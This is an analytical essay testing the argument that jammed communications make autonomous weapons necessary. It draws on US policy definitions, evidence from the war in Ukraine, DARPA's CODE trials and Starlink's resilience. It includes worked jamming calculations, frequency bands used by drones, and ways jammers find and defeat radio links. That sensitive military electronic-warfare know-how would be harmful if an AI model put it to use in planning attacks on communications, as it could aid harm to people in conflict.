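# Whether losing communications forces weapons to become autonomous

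## The argument that jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary

An autonomous weapon can pick a target and attack it without a person approving that particular attack. Armed forces give several reasons for wanting such weapons. One of the most common is that an enemy can jam or otherwise cut the connection between a weapon and its remote operator, so the weapon should be able to complete an attack alone. The war in Ukraine has given this argument much of its present weight, because drones are used heavily there and those with human pilots depend on their connection to the pilot. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, a June 2026 analysis by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, attributes 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the zone along the front line to drones.

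The connection between operator and weapon has two parts. The command link carries instructions to the weapon, such as to turn, climb, arm the warhead or dive, and the video link sends back the picture from its camera. Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver can no longer make out the signal meant for it. Commands are easier to protect against jamming because they require far less data than video, so an operator may lose the picture but still be able to steer the weapon. Without the picture, the operator will probably miss a moving vehicle.

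Jamming satellite navigation is different from jamming communications, though accounts of electronic warfare often mention the two together. A weapon uses signals from GPS and similar satellites to work out its position. If those signals are jammed, the weapon can't use them to locate itself, but its operator can still send it commands.

Much of the debate takes its definition of "autonomous" from US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can stop, as long as they can proceed without the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks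 is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So a drone sent to destroy six particular tanks by a bridge is semi-autonomous, while the same drone ordered to destroy any tank of that model is autonomous, even if none of its components have changed.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive forbids neither. Horowitz (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office drafted it, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for some autonomous weapons, two extra rounds of review by senior officials. An unnamed defence official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive's wording supports Horowitz. That wording may change, because a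 presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### The premises and the people who hold them

Laid out in steps, the argument from jamming runs as follows.

1. A capable enemy will cut the links between weapons and their operators.
2. No affordable substitute link will survive.
3. A weapon without a link must choose its own targets or be useless.

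Therefore armed forces must field weapons that choose their own targets.

Swope (2024) states nearly all of this argument in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*. Swope, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says jammers and jam-resistant radios overtake one another so fast that what works one week may be obsolete the next. He expects no "silver bullet" and concludes that nobody can count on human control from one mission to the next. Soldiers who lose contact with their commanders can still fight and win, he argues, but "If remotely operated machines are cut off, they do not work." His remedy is machines "deciding autonomously what to destroy and who to kill in ambiguous battlefield conditions".

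Jamming a wide stretch of the radio spectrum normally hurts the jammer's own side too. An army whose weapons need no communication links avoids that harm, so Swope thinks Russia and China will probably jam more once they have such weapons, which would increase the pressure to make weapons autonomous.

Still, Swope claims less than the argument requires. He writes that "there will be times when the jammers win," which implies that at other times they will lose. He grants that large constellations of satellites have given some protection, although he reports growing Russian success against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He recommends weapons with two modes, one with a human approving attacks and one without, so that commanders use full autonomy only where conditions call for it. If links sometimes fail, a weapon needs something sensible to do when its link fails, but it does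 not follow that it has to choose targets.

Horowitz considers autonomous weapon systems "increasingly critical" because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific "without reliable communications".

### Four ways to lose a link

Jamming is only one way a weapon can lose communications. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block radio, so a drone that flies low enough or far enough loses contact even without enemy interference. A force may also keep radio silence because transmitting can reveal its position. Swope describes Ukrainian munitions that appear to home in on Russian jammers, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A company that owns the satellites may also switch off the service. Horowitz and colleagues,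 writing about Ukraine, count Starlink among the suppliers they call "mercurial".

The first premise is about what a capable enemy will do, so it applies only to jamming. Planners know about terrain and distance before launch, so they can send up a relay drone to pass signals between the operator and the weapon, or have someone choose the target in advance. Radio silence is the force's own decision and need not be total. A weapon that transmits nothing can still receive, so a distant operator can call off an attack without revealing the weapon, although the operator gets no picture to judge by. When a provider withdraws its service, every weapon that depends on it loses contact at once, regardless of terrain or the enemy's equipment. The obvious remedies are a second provider or satellites of one's own.

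Advocates of autonomy are tempted to add these situations together because autonomy would help in all of them, but they are separate problems, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. Losing radio contact in a valley doesn't show how strong Russian jammers are, nor does one drone's success against a jammer help predict next year's satellite contract.

### What the software has to take over

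When a weapon loses its communications link, for whatever reason, the tasks that software might take over vary enormously in how much they leave to the machine.

| Task | What a person has already settled | Class under the 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigating | Where to go | Depends on who selects the target |
| Staying on a target (target lock) | The individual object to hit | Semi-autonomous |
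| Searching for a type of target (target search) | The type, usually with an area and a time | Autonomous |
| Choosing among targets | The mission, perhaps some priorities | Autonomous, unless an operator selected the whole group |

Navigation software replaces the missing GPS signal or pilot, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images. Target lock keeps a weapon on an object that a human has chosen, even after the link fails. Target search is a much larger step, because the software looks for a type of target and attacks what it finds without a human picking out the individual object. Humans can still set limits before launch on the area, time and type of target. Choosing among targets goes further, because the software has to decide which of several candidates to attack, or whether to attack any of them.

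The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. The directive classifies some homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that the selected target is the only one in the seeker's view. It also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to prioritise targets within a group that an operator has selected. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. An operator with a working link could select targets again, but if the link is lost, the semi-autonomous attack becomes very similar to a search for targets.

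The conclusion requires the third premise to mean that a weapon without a link must search for targets or choose among them. Taken literally, that claim is false, because fire-and-forget missiles already fly to targets that their crews selected and need no further contact. The much weaker claim that a weapon without a link must do something for itself is undisputed, but it doesn't support the conclusion.

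Writers apply the argument to different tasks. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn call alternatives such as AI or autonomy "vital" when jamming destroys the communications link. Their example is the TFL-1, a Ukrainian target-lock system that can continue without its data link after a human has chosen the target. Swope applies the same argument to machines that decide whom to kill in ambiguous conditions, the most demanding task of all. The Department of Defense distinguished between the two tasks in 2012, when it required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select new targets after losing communications.

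Horowitz's own examples from 2025 support the strong reading better. In one, a pilot launches an air-to-air missile where no communications work. The missile switches on its seeker, uses computer vision to look for a target and attacks, and nobody can call it back. In the other, uncrewed aircraft have authority to find and shoot down enemy bombers in an active war zone. In the second example at least, the commander may not know at take-off which bombers will be there, and so would have no object to lock on to. Horowitz does not extend this to every weapon. As a rule of thumb, he says the software is easier to trust the "cleaner" the battlefield is, and he rates an autonomous tank among the hardest things to build and test.

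Reports from actual wars are ambiguous in the same way. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya engaging convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the drones were fully autonomous, which STM, the manufacturer, disputes. The missing connection does not show whether they were, because a drone may have lost contact before or after somebody chose its target.

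Critics of autonomous weapons have mostly disputed the argument's conclusion rather than its premises. The law professor Heller, who defends such weapons, finds in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that nearly every critique rests on the idea that machines should not kill because they are not human. That objection, if right, applies whether or not communications are jammed. In February 2023, Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for national law and a treaty to prohibit and regulate the weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban. In June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to express concern about any rewrite of the directive that curtails the human judgement of commanders and operators.

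The two camps disagree less about some tasks than their language suggests. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur whom Heller quotes, held that "each instance calling for its use requires that a human being should decide afresh". Target lock arguably meets that standard, because a person chose the target seconds or minutes earlier, but target search does not. Heller replies that software only executes rules that people gave it, so whenever such a weapon fires, a human has already decided to kill, though earlier and in more general terms. The camps disagree about target search and tasks beyond it, which is also where the jamming argument most needs proof.

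### The arguments from speed and from manpower

Two other arguments for autonomy are often made alongside this one. One is that humans react too slowly. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 to protect ships at close range. Normally a sailor controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode. The sailor is aboard the ship, and no communications link has failed. The Pentagon also cited speed when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, writing that "the speed of future warfare" and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

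The manpower argument is that armies have too few operators for the number of drones they want to fly. Anduril, an American weapons company, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". But its chief executive said in 2023 that when one of its Altius drones identifies a potential target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. The software saves labour by flying the drone and searching for targets, while the operator's decision reaches the drone over a communications link. This version of the manpower argument therefore depends on the same connection that the jamming argument assumes will be lost.

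Official enthusiasm for autonomy is therefore weak evidence that links are failing, because militaries could want it for other reasons even if their communications were reliable. Heller (2023) named precision, speed and the protection of one's own troops as the advantages driving the race. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in The Straits Times, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited pace, cheap technology and quantity when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange".

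### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test the premise that a capable enemy cuts links by counting how many weapons flying under heavy jamming lost their command or video link, and recording how far from the target they lost it and for how long. Timing matters as much as frequency, because a person has already decided to attack when a drone loses video in the last seconds of its dive, but may not have decided when it loses contact soon after launch. Months of steady operation against a first-rate jammer would be evidence against the premise, while reports of jammed GPS would neither support nor weaken it.

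The claim that no affordable substitute survives is easier to refute, at least in part, because one cheap link that works refutes it for every mission within that link's reach. Horowitz and his colleagues mention a candidate, the fibre-optic drone, which its pilot controls through a thin glass cable that the drone unreels in flight. Defenders of the claim would have to identify missions beyond the reach of cables, relays and jam-resistant radios. They would also have to compare the price of a better link with the full cost of target search, including sensors, software, testing and the weapons wasted on wrong targets.

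Hit rates are the key evidence for whether a weapon without a link must choose its own targets or be useless. If weapons with target lock hit their targets nearly as often after losing contact as before, the premise is false for those missions. It holds when nobody could have picked the target while the link still worked, as with a vehicle that no one has yet seen at launch. Even then, the conclusion depends on a condition missing from the three premises, that the searching weapon finds the right object and spares the wrong ones often enough to be better than sending a different weapon or calling off the mission.

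## How jamming cuts a radio link and how radios resist it

A jammer works by overpowering a signal where it is received. The textbook *EW 102* states that "you can only jam the receiver". A drone's connection has one receiver on the drone, for the operator's commands, and another at the operator's ground station, for the camera picture. To block both, an enemy has to overpower the commands at the drone and the picture at the ground station, which may be ten kilometres from the drone.

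A jammer mounted on a tank is therefore well placed to block the commands sent to a drone diving at that tank, but poorly placed to block the video the drone sends back. The link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, ranks blocking both directions as ideal for the jammer, blocking one as next best, and blocking neither as failure.

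A drone is more likely to lose only commands or only video when the two use separate frequencies. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026) describes three commercial drones. The Hubsan H501S receives commands at 2.4 GHz and sends video at 5.8 GHz, the DJI Phantom 3 4K does the reverse, and the DJI Mavic Mini uses 5.8 GHz for both. Strong enough jamming at 5.8 GHz alone would cut the Hubsan's video but not its commands, the Phantom's commands but not its video, and both on the Mavic.

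### Power and distance

In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. At whichever receiver is under attack, the strength of the jamming relative to the signal is

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ transmitter power) × (transmitter distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver. The powers include the effect of the antennas, because an antenna that concentrates its output in one direction sends a stronger signal that way, as a more powerful transmitter would. The U.S. Army's *FM 34-40-7*, a manual on jamming, teaches planners of jamming missions to calculate the least power a jammer needs and the greatest distance from the target receiver at which it will still work.

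Engineers give such ratios in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times as strong, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times.

Because a radio signal's power falls with the square of distance, halving the distance between the operator and the drone strengthens the received signal as much as quadrupling the transmitter's power. If the operator gets close enough, the signal matches or exceeds the jamming, an effect known as burn-through.

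Distance matters even more near the ground, where reflections off the earth interfere with the direct wave and the signal falls with the fourth power of distance. Warrington uses this rule for ground radios with antennas no more than a few metres high. In his example, a jammer is 4 km from a receiver and a friendly radio is 3 km from it, and the jamming signal is about 3 dB stronger at the receiver. The friendly radio has to come within 2.5 km of the receiver to match it. If the jammer moves to 3 km from the receiver, the friendly radio has to come within 1.9 km.

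A drone high over a field is close to the open-air case, but as it descends to attack, it moves towards the other rule because the ground and everything standing on it obstruct the signal. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes this problem from experience. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles showing the drone's camera picture. With the pilot up to 10 km away, the drones began to lose their connection near the ground even without enemy interference. His team sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way, but this was of little use when the target was a doorway.

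### A worked example on the command link

Suppose an operator with a 1 W transmitter is 10 km from a drone, and a 10 W jammer is 1 km from it. The jammer has ten times the power, and being ten times closer makes its signal another hundred times stronger, because received power falls with the square of distance. The jamming therefore reaches the drone a thousand times (30 dB) stronger than the commands, and an ordinary radio can't recover them.

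A radio can offset much of the jammer's advantage by sending data at a low rate over a wide band. In direct-sequence spreading, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a long, fast code, which spreads the signal across the band. The receiver uses the same code to gather the signal back into a narrow slice. The jamming doesn't match the code, so it stays spread across the band and the receiver filters most of it out. The benefit, called processing gain, is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate.

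In a band 20 MHz wide, a data stream of 50 kilobits per second (kbit/s) has a processing gain of 400, or 26 dB. That is less than the jammer's 30 dB lead, so the link fails. At 2 kbit/s the gain is 10,000, or 40 dB, and the message gets through with a margin of 10 dB. A real receiver needs some of that margin because the signal has to be clearly stronger than the remaining jamming.

The other remedy is to shorten the distance the signal travels. A relay drone with the same 1 W transmitter, 1 km from the attacking drone, takes away the jammer's advantage in distance. The jamming is then only 10 dB stronger than the signal, and even 50 kbit/s gets through. The relay also has to receive the operator's signal. If it stays 2 km from the jammer and 9 km from the operator, the jamming there is 23 dB stronger than that signal, which leaves the 50 kbit/s stream a margin of only 3 dB.

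The same calculation applies to the return path. The jammer is about as far from the operator's ground station as the drone is, so if the drone also transmits at 1 W, the jamming is only 10 dB stronger than the drone's signal. Live digital video at, say, 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s) has a processing gain of only 6 dB, so it fails. Still pictures at 50 kbit/s have a gain of 26 dB and get through easily.

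| Traffic | Data rate | Lead of the jamming | Processing gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commands from 10 km | 50 kbit/s | 30 dB | 26 dB | Fails |
| Commands from 10 km | 2 kbit/s | 30 dB | 40 dB | Gets through |
| Commands from a relay 1 km away | 50 kbit/s | 10 dB | 26 dB | Gets through |
| Live video to the operator | 5 Mbit/s | 10 dB | 6 dB | Fails |
| Still pictures to the operator | 50 kbit/s | 10 dB | 26 dB | Gets through |

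So video can fail even where the geometry favours it, because it needs so much data. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, found much the same pattern when he visited a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. Ukrainian control radios, which their makers adapted from hobbyists' software, had proved remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. They switch channels automatically, carry more than one receiver and alert the pilot to jamming. Video remained the weak point for both armies. An engineer told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than take over the drone, and that analogue video is easy to detect and overpower.

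The table assumes the drone is 1 km from the jammer. If the jammer is at the target, the jamming gets stronger as the drone approaches. On the same figures, the 50 kbit/s command stream is lost about 1.6 km from the target and the 2 kbit/s stream about 300 metres from it. No radio link to a distant operator lasts all the way to the target. But a drone flying at 60 km/h covers the last 300 metres in 18 seconds, and a person can have approved the attack long before then.

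Flying low makes the link easier to jam. Under the fourth-power rule, and with antennas of equal height, the jammer's signal in the example would be 50 dB stronger than the link's, and even the 2 kbit/s commands would fail. The relay 1 km away would still get through, since it is no farther from the drone than the jammer is.

Jammer operators must guess which frequencies to jam. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers and Australian officials. She reports that FPV drones operated mainly at 868 and 915 MHz in 2023, and that the range widened to roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz between 2024 and 2025. Electronic warfare units along the front lack the equipment to cover this whole range, so they leave gaps. A jammer that spreads its output evenly over 900 MHz puts only one forty-fifth of it into any given 20 MHz. In the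 worked example, this weakens the jamming by about 16.5 dB, and the 50 kbit/s commands get through without a relay.

Adaptive jammers detect which frequencies are in use and concentrate their power on them. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), they can defeat the usual protections on small drones. The survey also notes that engineers have no standard test for comparing how well small drones resist jamming, so makers' claims are hard to judge. Schwennesen thinks Russian units could in principle trick the Ukrainian control radios, whose channel pattern is predictable, but that in practice they are much better at jamming whole bands with noise.

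### Steering a drone and approving its attack

A pilot steering by hand needs commands to reach the drone many times a second and video to come back almost at once. Schwennesen reports that the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide whether an attack succeeds, which is one reason front-line units have kept analogue video despite its weakness. At 60 km/h a drone travels 1.3 metres in the extra 80 milliseconds, so the pilot can't protect the link by slowing it down.

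Someone who only approves an attack can do so over a very slow link. An approval might consist of a target's number, a yes or no, and a code that proves who sent it, perhaps 200 bits in all. Sending it takes a tenth of a second at 2 kbit/s. At 200 bits per second it takes one second, and the link's processing gain rises to 50 dB. So as jamming gets stronger, live piloting fails well before brief approvals do.

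A weapon that can't be piloted remotely can still leave the choice of target to an operator. It can fly itself, find candidates, send a picture of one and wait for an answer. But the picture may be several seconds old when the answer arrives, and the target may have moved or gone behind a building. A small, coarse image may be enough to recognise a tank, but it is poor evidence that a man in a field is a soldier, or that he isn't trying to surrender.

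In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a programme around this arrangement called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes the starting problem: each uncrewed aircraft needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. DARPA wanted a group of CODE aircraft to assess their own situation and recommend joint actions, which a single mission supervisor would approve or disapprove.

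Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, told the journalist Kelsey Atherton in 2018 that the programme's technical specifications required developers to assume a link of no more than 50 kbit/s back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s home modem. Scharre estimated that this could carry a snapshot of a military object "maybe every other second", which works out at around 12 kilobytes a picture.

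DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests of the software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander supervised at the start. When the testers degraded or removed communications, the aircraft continued the mission without live direction. They searched for and engaged targets, including some not in the plan, inside a simulated air defence system and without satellite navigation.

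In the final demonstration in February 2019, six aircraft flew four runs with up to 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) contrasted the result with older practice, in which an aircraft that lost contact returned to its last programmed mission. The agency then handed the software to the Navy.

Both camps in the debate could cite CODE. DARPA designed it so that a person could keep approving attacks over a very poor link, then showed that the aircraft would carry on with no link. An aircraft that engages an unplanned target without a link is doing target search.

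The trials made a fair case that software can keep a group of aircraft working together in radio silence, but they are thin evidence about combat. The targets and defences were simulated, and the aircraft in the final demonstration had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind. DARPA's two announcements give no hit rate and no count of wrong identifications, so readers cannot tell from them how often the software would have attacked the wrong thing. The announcements also leave open whether a real jammer ever cut the links.

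### Links that are hard to find

An enemy who can't find a radio signal can't aim a jammer at it or shell the people beside the antenna. Hard-to-detect datalinks hide their signals by combining several techniques, most of which also help against jamming.

The first defense is direct-sequence spreading. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that it can push a signal below the noise floor, the faint background hiss that every receiver picks up. A receiver with the right code can still recover the signal, while an enemy without the code hears at most slightly more hiss. Spreading does not extend range, however, because the receiver still has to collect enough energy to overcome its own noise.

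Frequency hopping moves the signal from channel to channel in an order shared only by the two radios. Jamming a few channels spoils a few hops, which error correction can repair, and jamming every channel leaves little power for each. The remaining option is to detect each hop and jam it before the next. Radio waves take about 10 microseconds to travel 3 km, so if the route through the jammer is 3 km longer than the direct one, a radio that changes channel every few microseconds has already moved on when the jamming arrives, though cheap drones hop far more slowly.

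Narrow beams concentrate the transmitter's power on the receiver. A directional antenna on the drone can also receive the operator's signal strongly and the jammer's weakly, because the operator is usually behind the drone during an attack and the jammer in front. If the antenna receives the operator's signal with 20 dB more gain than the jammer's, the jammer's advantage in the worked example drops from 30 dB to 10 dB.

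Small drones tilt and turn constantly, and antennas that can keep pointing the right way are expensive and add weight. Larger Ukrainian drones already carry similar antennas to protect satellite navigation, and Schwennesen says these are expensive and need a lot of processing power. The beam also continues past the drone, so an operator who points one at a drone over enemy lines is also pointing it at the enemy.

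Power control means transmitting no more strongly than the distance requires. An operator who is being jammed wants to raise the power to overcome the interference, but this makes the transmitter easier to detect. It also drains the battery, which the *Survey of Security Challenges* names as the limit on small drones.

Laser links replace radio with a narrow beam of light. A radio receiver can't detect the beam, and a jammer would have to shine its own light into the receiving lens. But cloud, fog and smoke can block the beam. Both ends also need a clear view of each other and very steady aim, which is much easier for a satellite or a large aircraft than for a quadcopter diving at a truck.

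The basic designs of the military versions are public. Link 16, the data network that NATO aircraft and ships share, changes frequency every 13 microseconds. The F-35 fighter has a link that sends narrow beams from one aircraft to the next, so that a stealthy formation can communicate without being detected. American and Israeli F-35s have flown in combat, but public accounts don't reveal how often enemy receivers detected the link or whether anyone tried to jam it.

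That silence is understandable, since publishing a failure would help an enemy and publishing a success would show the enemy what to work on. But people without access to classified results can't tell whether the best links would survive a first-rate opponent, so claims either way rest on design principles and trust. Even if a fighter's link does resist jamming, an army may not be able to afford a comparable one for a drone that it means to crash.

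Units in Ukraine use cruder methods. Schwennesen saw them move video to unusual frequencies above 7 GHz and shift other signals into the Ku band, where they blend in with satellite traffic. The signals can still be detected, so this works only until the Russians start looking there. Molloy reports a wider change from analogue to digital video with frequency hopping. One of her interviewees explained that with the analogue system, anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch the pilot's picture and see which target the drone was heading for.

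### Why forces go silent

Radio transmissions can give away a drone operator's position. Russian and Ukrainian forces both used drones from the Chinese company DJI early in the war, and DJI sold a system called AeroScope that airports and government sites could use to detect them. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) reports that Russian units used AeroScope to locate Ukrainian operators and direct artillery at them. Ukrainian operators responded with free software that turned off the transmissions AeroScope detected, and with signals that imitated nonexistent drones.

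The hunt has since become systematic. Jack Watling, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, studied Russian tactics with Ukrainian brigades in 2025. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian forces using drones to find Ukrainian pilots, jammers, radars and command posts, then hitting them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic drones. Forces News covered a paper by his RUSI colleague Justin Bronk, who linked a summer's rise in operator deaths to Russian attacks on the hides where operators work. Molloy calls the operator "Target #1" and compares the job with that of the radio operator in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

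The Russians aim to kill operators and also, Watling says, to push the survivors back from the front and so shorten the reach of their drones. Retreating also makes the drones easier to jam. By the jamming ratio, an operator who moves back from 10 km to 14 km roughly doubles the jammer's advantage, even though the jammer hasn't changed. A count of drones lost to jamming will therefore include some that artillery made vulnerable by forcing their operators back.

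Operators reduce the danger by keeping away from their equipment. Molloy advises setting the ground station and antennas apart from both the operator and the commander, because the enemy homes in on the equipment's signals. Some Ukrainian crews work much farther away. In March 2026 remotely operated interceptor drones destroyed Russian attack drones in the first confirmed success of its kind, and the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the following month that pilots could work hundreds or even thousands of kilometres from the fight. However, an antenna near the front still transmits to the drone, and the enemy can destroy it.

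Jammers are at even more risk of being located and struck, because they must transmit at high power to work. Horowitz and colleagues credit Ukrainian strikes on electronic warfare and radar sites with part of Ukraine's success in the spring of 2026. A Russian commander can reduce the risk by switching on a powerful jammer only when drones approach, rather than running it all day, but must then detect the drones first.

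Radio silence is thus a real reason to want weapons that need no link, even if no radio could be jammed. The strength of this reason depends on how much a force has to transmit. An ordinary FPV drone sends video for as long as it flies, and Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions. A weapon that needs approval could send a single snapshot, which takes two seconds at 50 kbit/s. It would give the enemy far less signal to detect than continuous video does, though still more than a weapon that never transmits.

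### How many sorties jamming ends

Jajcay counted the outcomes of his team's drone flights in the Donbas, in what he calls one of the hottest sectors of the front. In 43 per cent of sorties the drone hit the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian units had switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least 3 per cent because another drone was using the same frequency. In about 10 per cent the drone hit the target but the warhead didn't go off. If these groups don't overlap, flat batteries, collisions with trees and power lines, misses and signals lost behind hills account for roughly the remaining tenth.

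Enemy jamming caused just over half of all failures, but more drones got through than jamming brought down.

The 31 per cent may be too low a measure of jamming's effect on the team. It covers only drones that took off, and Jajcay's team refused missions when weather, technical faults or interference made a hit impossible. Counting those refusals lowers his success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, which implies 43 to 115 refused missions for every 100 flown. He doesn't say how many refusals were due to jamming. On the other hand, he thinks the 31 per cent could have been lower if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly at work.

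An average loss rate also hides how uneven jamming is. Jajcay writes that when jammers were available and switched on, FPV operations became "effectively impossible". The loss rate presumably ranged from close to zero for targets without a jammer to close to total for those with a working jammer beside them.

Jajcay's drones had about the weakest radios an army could use. They sent unencrypted analogue signals, frequency hopping was still rare, and as many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies. About a quarter of the drones could not take off, most often because of a fault in the radio receiver or video transmitter. One sortie cost about $500 in materiel. Jajcay recommends that NATO armies buy better-made attack drones such as the American Switchblade, which he describes as more expensive but more resistant to interference. His count is strong evidence that a capable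 enemy can cut cheap analogue links, but it is only weak evidence about radio links in general.

Other figures are harder to use. New America reported in 2023 that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month, mostly to electronic attack, but a loss rate can't be calculated without the number of flights. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* repeats a Russian unit's claim that nine in ten Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to reach their targets. The Russian side has an interest in a high number, and the article doesn't separate the effects of jamming from those of distance and terrain. In Jajcay's count, 57 per cent of sorties failed, but jamming did not cause all of those failures.

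Accounts from later in the war suggest that radios have improved since he left. Schwennesen concluded in 2026 that interference with control links "has not broken Ukraine’s small-drone ecosystem", though he gives no sortie count to compare with the 31 per cent. Molloy describes Ukraine's heavy Vampire bomber drones as resistant to electronic warfare. The Vampire was the most effective strike system of 2025 by the points system that the government uses to reward units.

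Russian drone use is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, cited a Ukrainian brigade in the Kharkiv area as saying that Russian forces there still relied largely on radio-controlled FPV drones. The brigade attributed this to a shortage of operators trained to fly fibre-optic drones, which cannot be jammed. Even so, the Russians probably would not have kept using mostly radio-controlled drones there if Ukrainian jammers had been stopping nearly all of them.

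## How well Starlink has held up in war

A Starlink terminal on a drone sends its signal to a satellite about 550 km above the earth, and the satellite relays it to a ground station and the internet. Hills and the horizon rarely block such a link, and the pilot can work from anywhere with an internet connection. SpaceX sells Starlink to civilians. The US government controls a military version, Starshield, which has heavier encryption. Reports from the front often use the name Starlink for both.

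Ukraine relied on these links in 2026 for what its soldiers call middle strike, attacks on targets about 35 to 300 km behind the front. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, describes crews of the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment using catapults to launch Zozulia attack drones, each the size of a small car, at night. Operators elsewhere in Ukraine then fly the drones by satellite. Farrell credits the American-built Hornet, which costs about $5,000 and carries a Starlink terminal, with exposing the Russian rear to attack. Ukrainian units have sent large numbers of Hornets against fuel and supply trucks.

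One of the regiment's soldiers told Farrell that the new drones "don't lose signal". A satisfied user's remark can't substitute for a loss rate. Even without one, the campaign is evidence against the claim that no affordable link survives, because it ran through spring and summer against an army with years of practice at jamming drones.

### Why thousands of moving satellites are hard to jam

A jammer can attack the receiver in the terminal or the one on the satellite.

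A jammer on the ground 5 km from a Starlink terminal is about 110 times closer to it than a satellite at 550 km, which gives the jammer a 41 dB advantage from distance alone. Traditional communications satellites stay over one spot on the earth in geostationary orbit, at about 36,000 km. Against one of those, the same jammer would have a 77 dB advantage. Starlink's lower orbit therefore reduces the jammer's advantage by 36 dB, although big geostationary satellites make up some of the difference with stronger transmitters.

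The terminal's antenna shuts out much of the remaining jamming, because it receives well only in a narrow beam pointed at the satellite. In *Is Starlink still the un-jammable panacea many had thought?* (Stephens, 2026), Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at RUSI, says a jammer would have to be around 20 metres away to have any hope of getting into that beam. On a drone the antenna faces the sky, so a jammer on the ground is behind it.

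A jammer targeting the satellite is almost the same distance from it as the terminal is, so neither gains an advantage from distance. The jammer needs only a dish, more power than a small terminal has, and good aim. A geostationary satellite is easy to aim at because it stays at one point in the sky. Its receiving beam may cover a whole country, so the jammer can be hundreds of kilometres from the terminals whose signals it is meant to block.

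Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, and each is overhead for only five to seven minutes, according to Inside GNSS's *Can Russia's Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* The Guarantor jammer's dishes have to follow one satellite and then swing to the next, while terminals may already have switched to another. The satellites can also adjust their antennas to receive very little from the direction of a jammer, a technique called nulling. Terminals close to the jammer lie in nearly the same direction, so they may lose their connection too. That would explain why a jammer of this kind affects only a small patch of ground.

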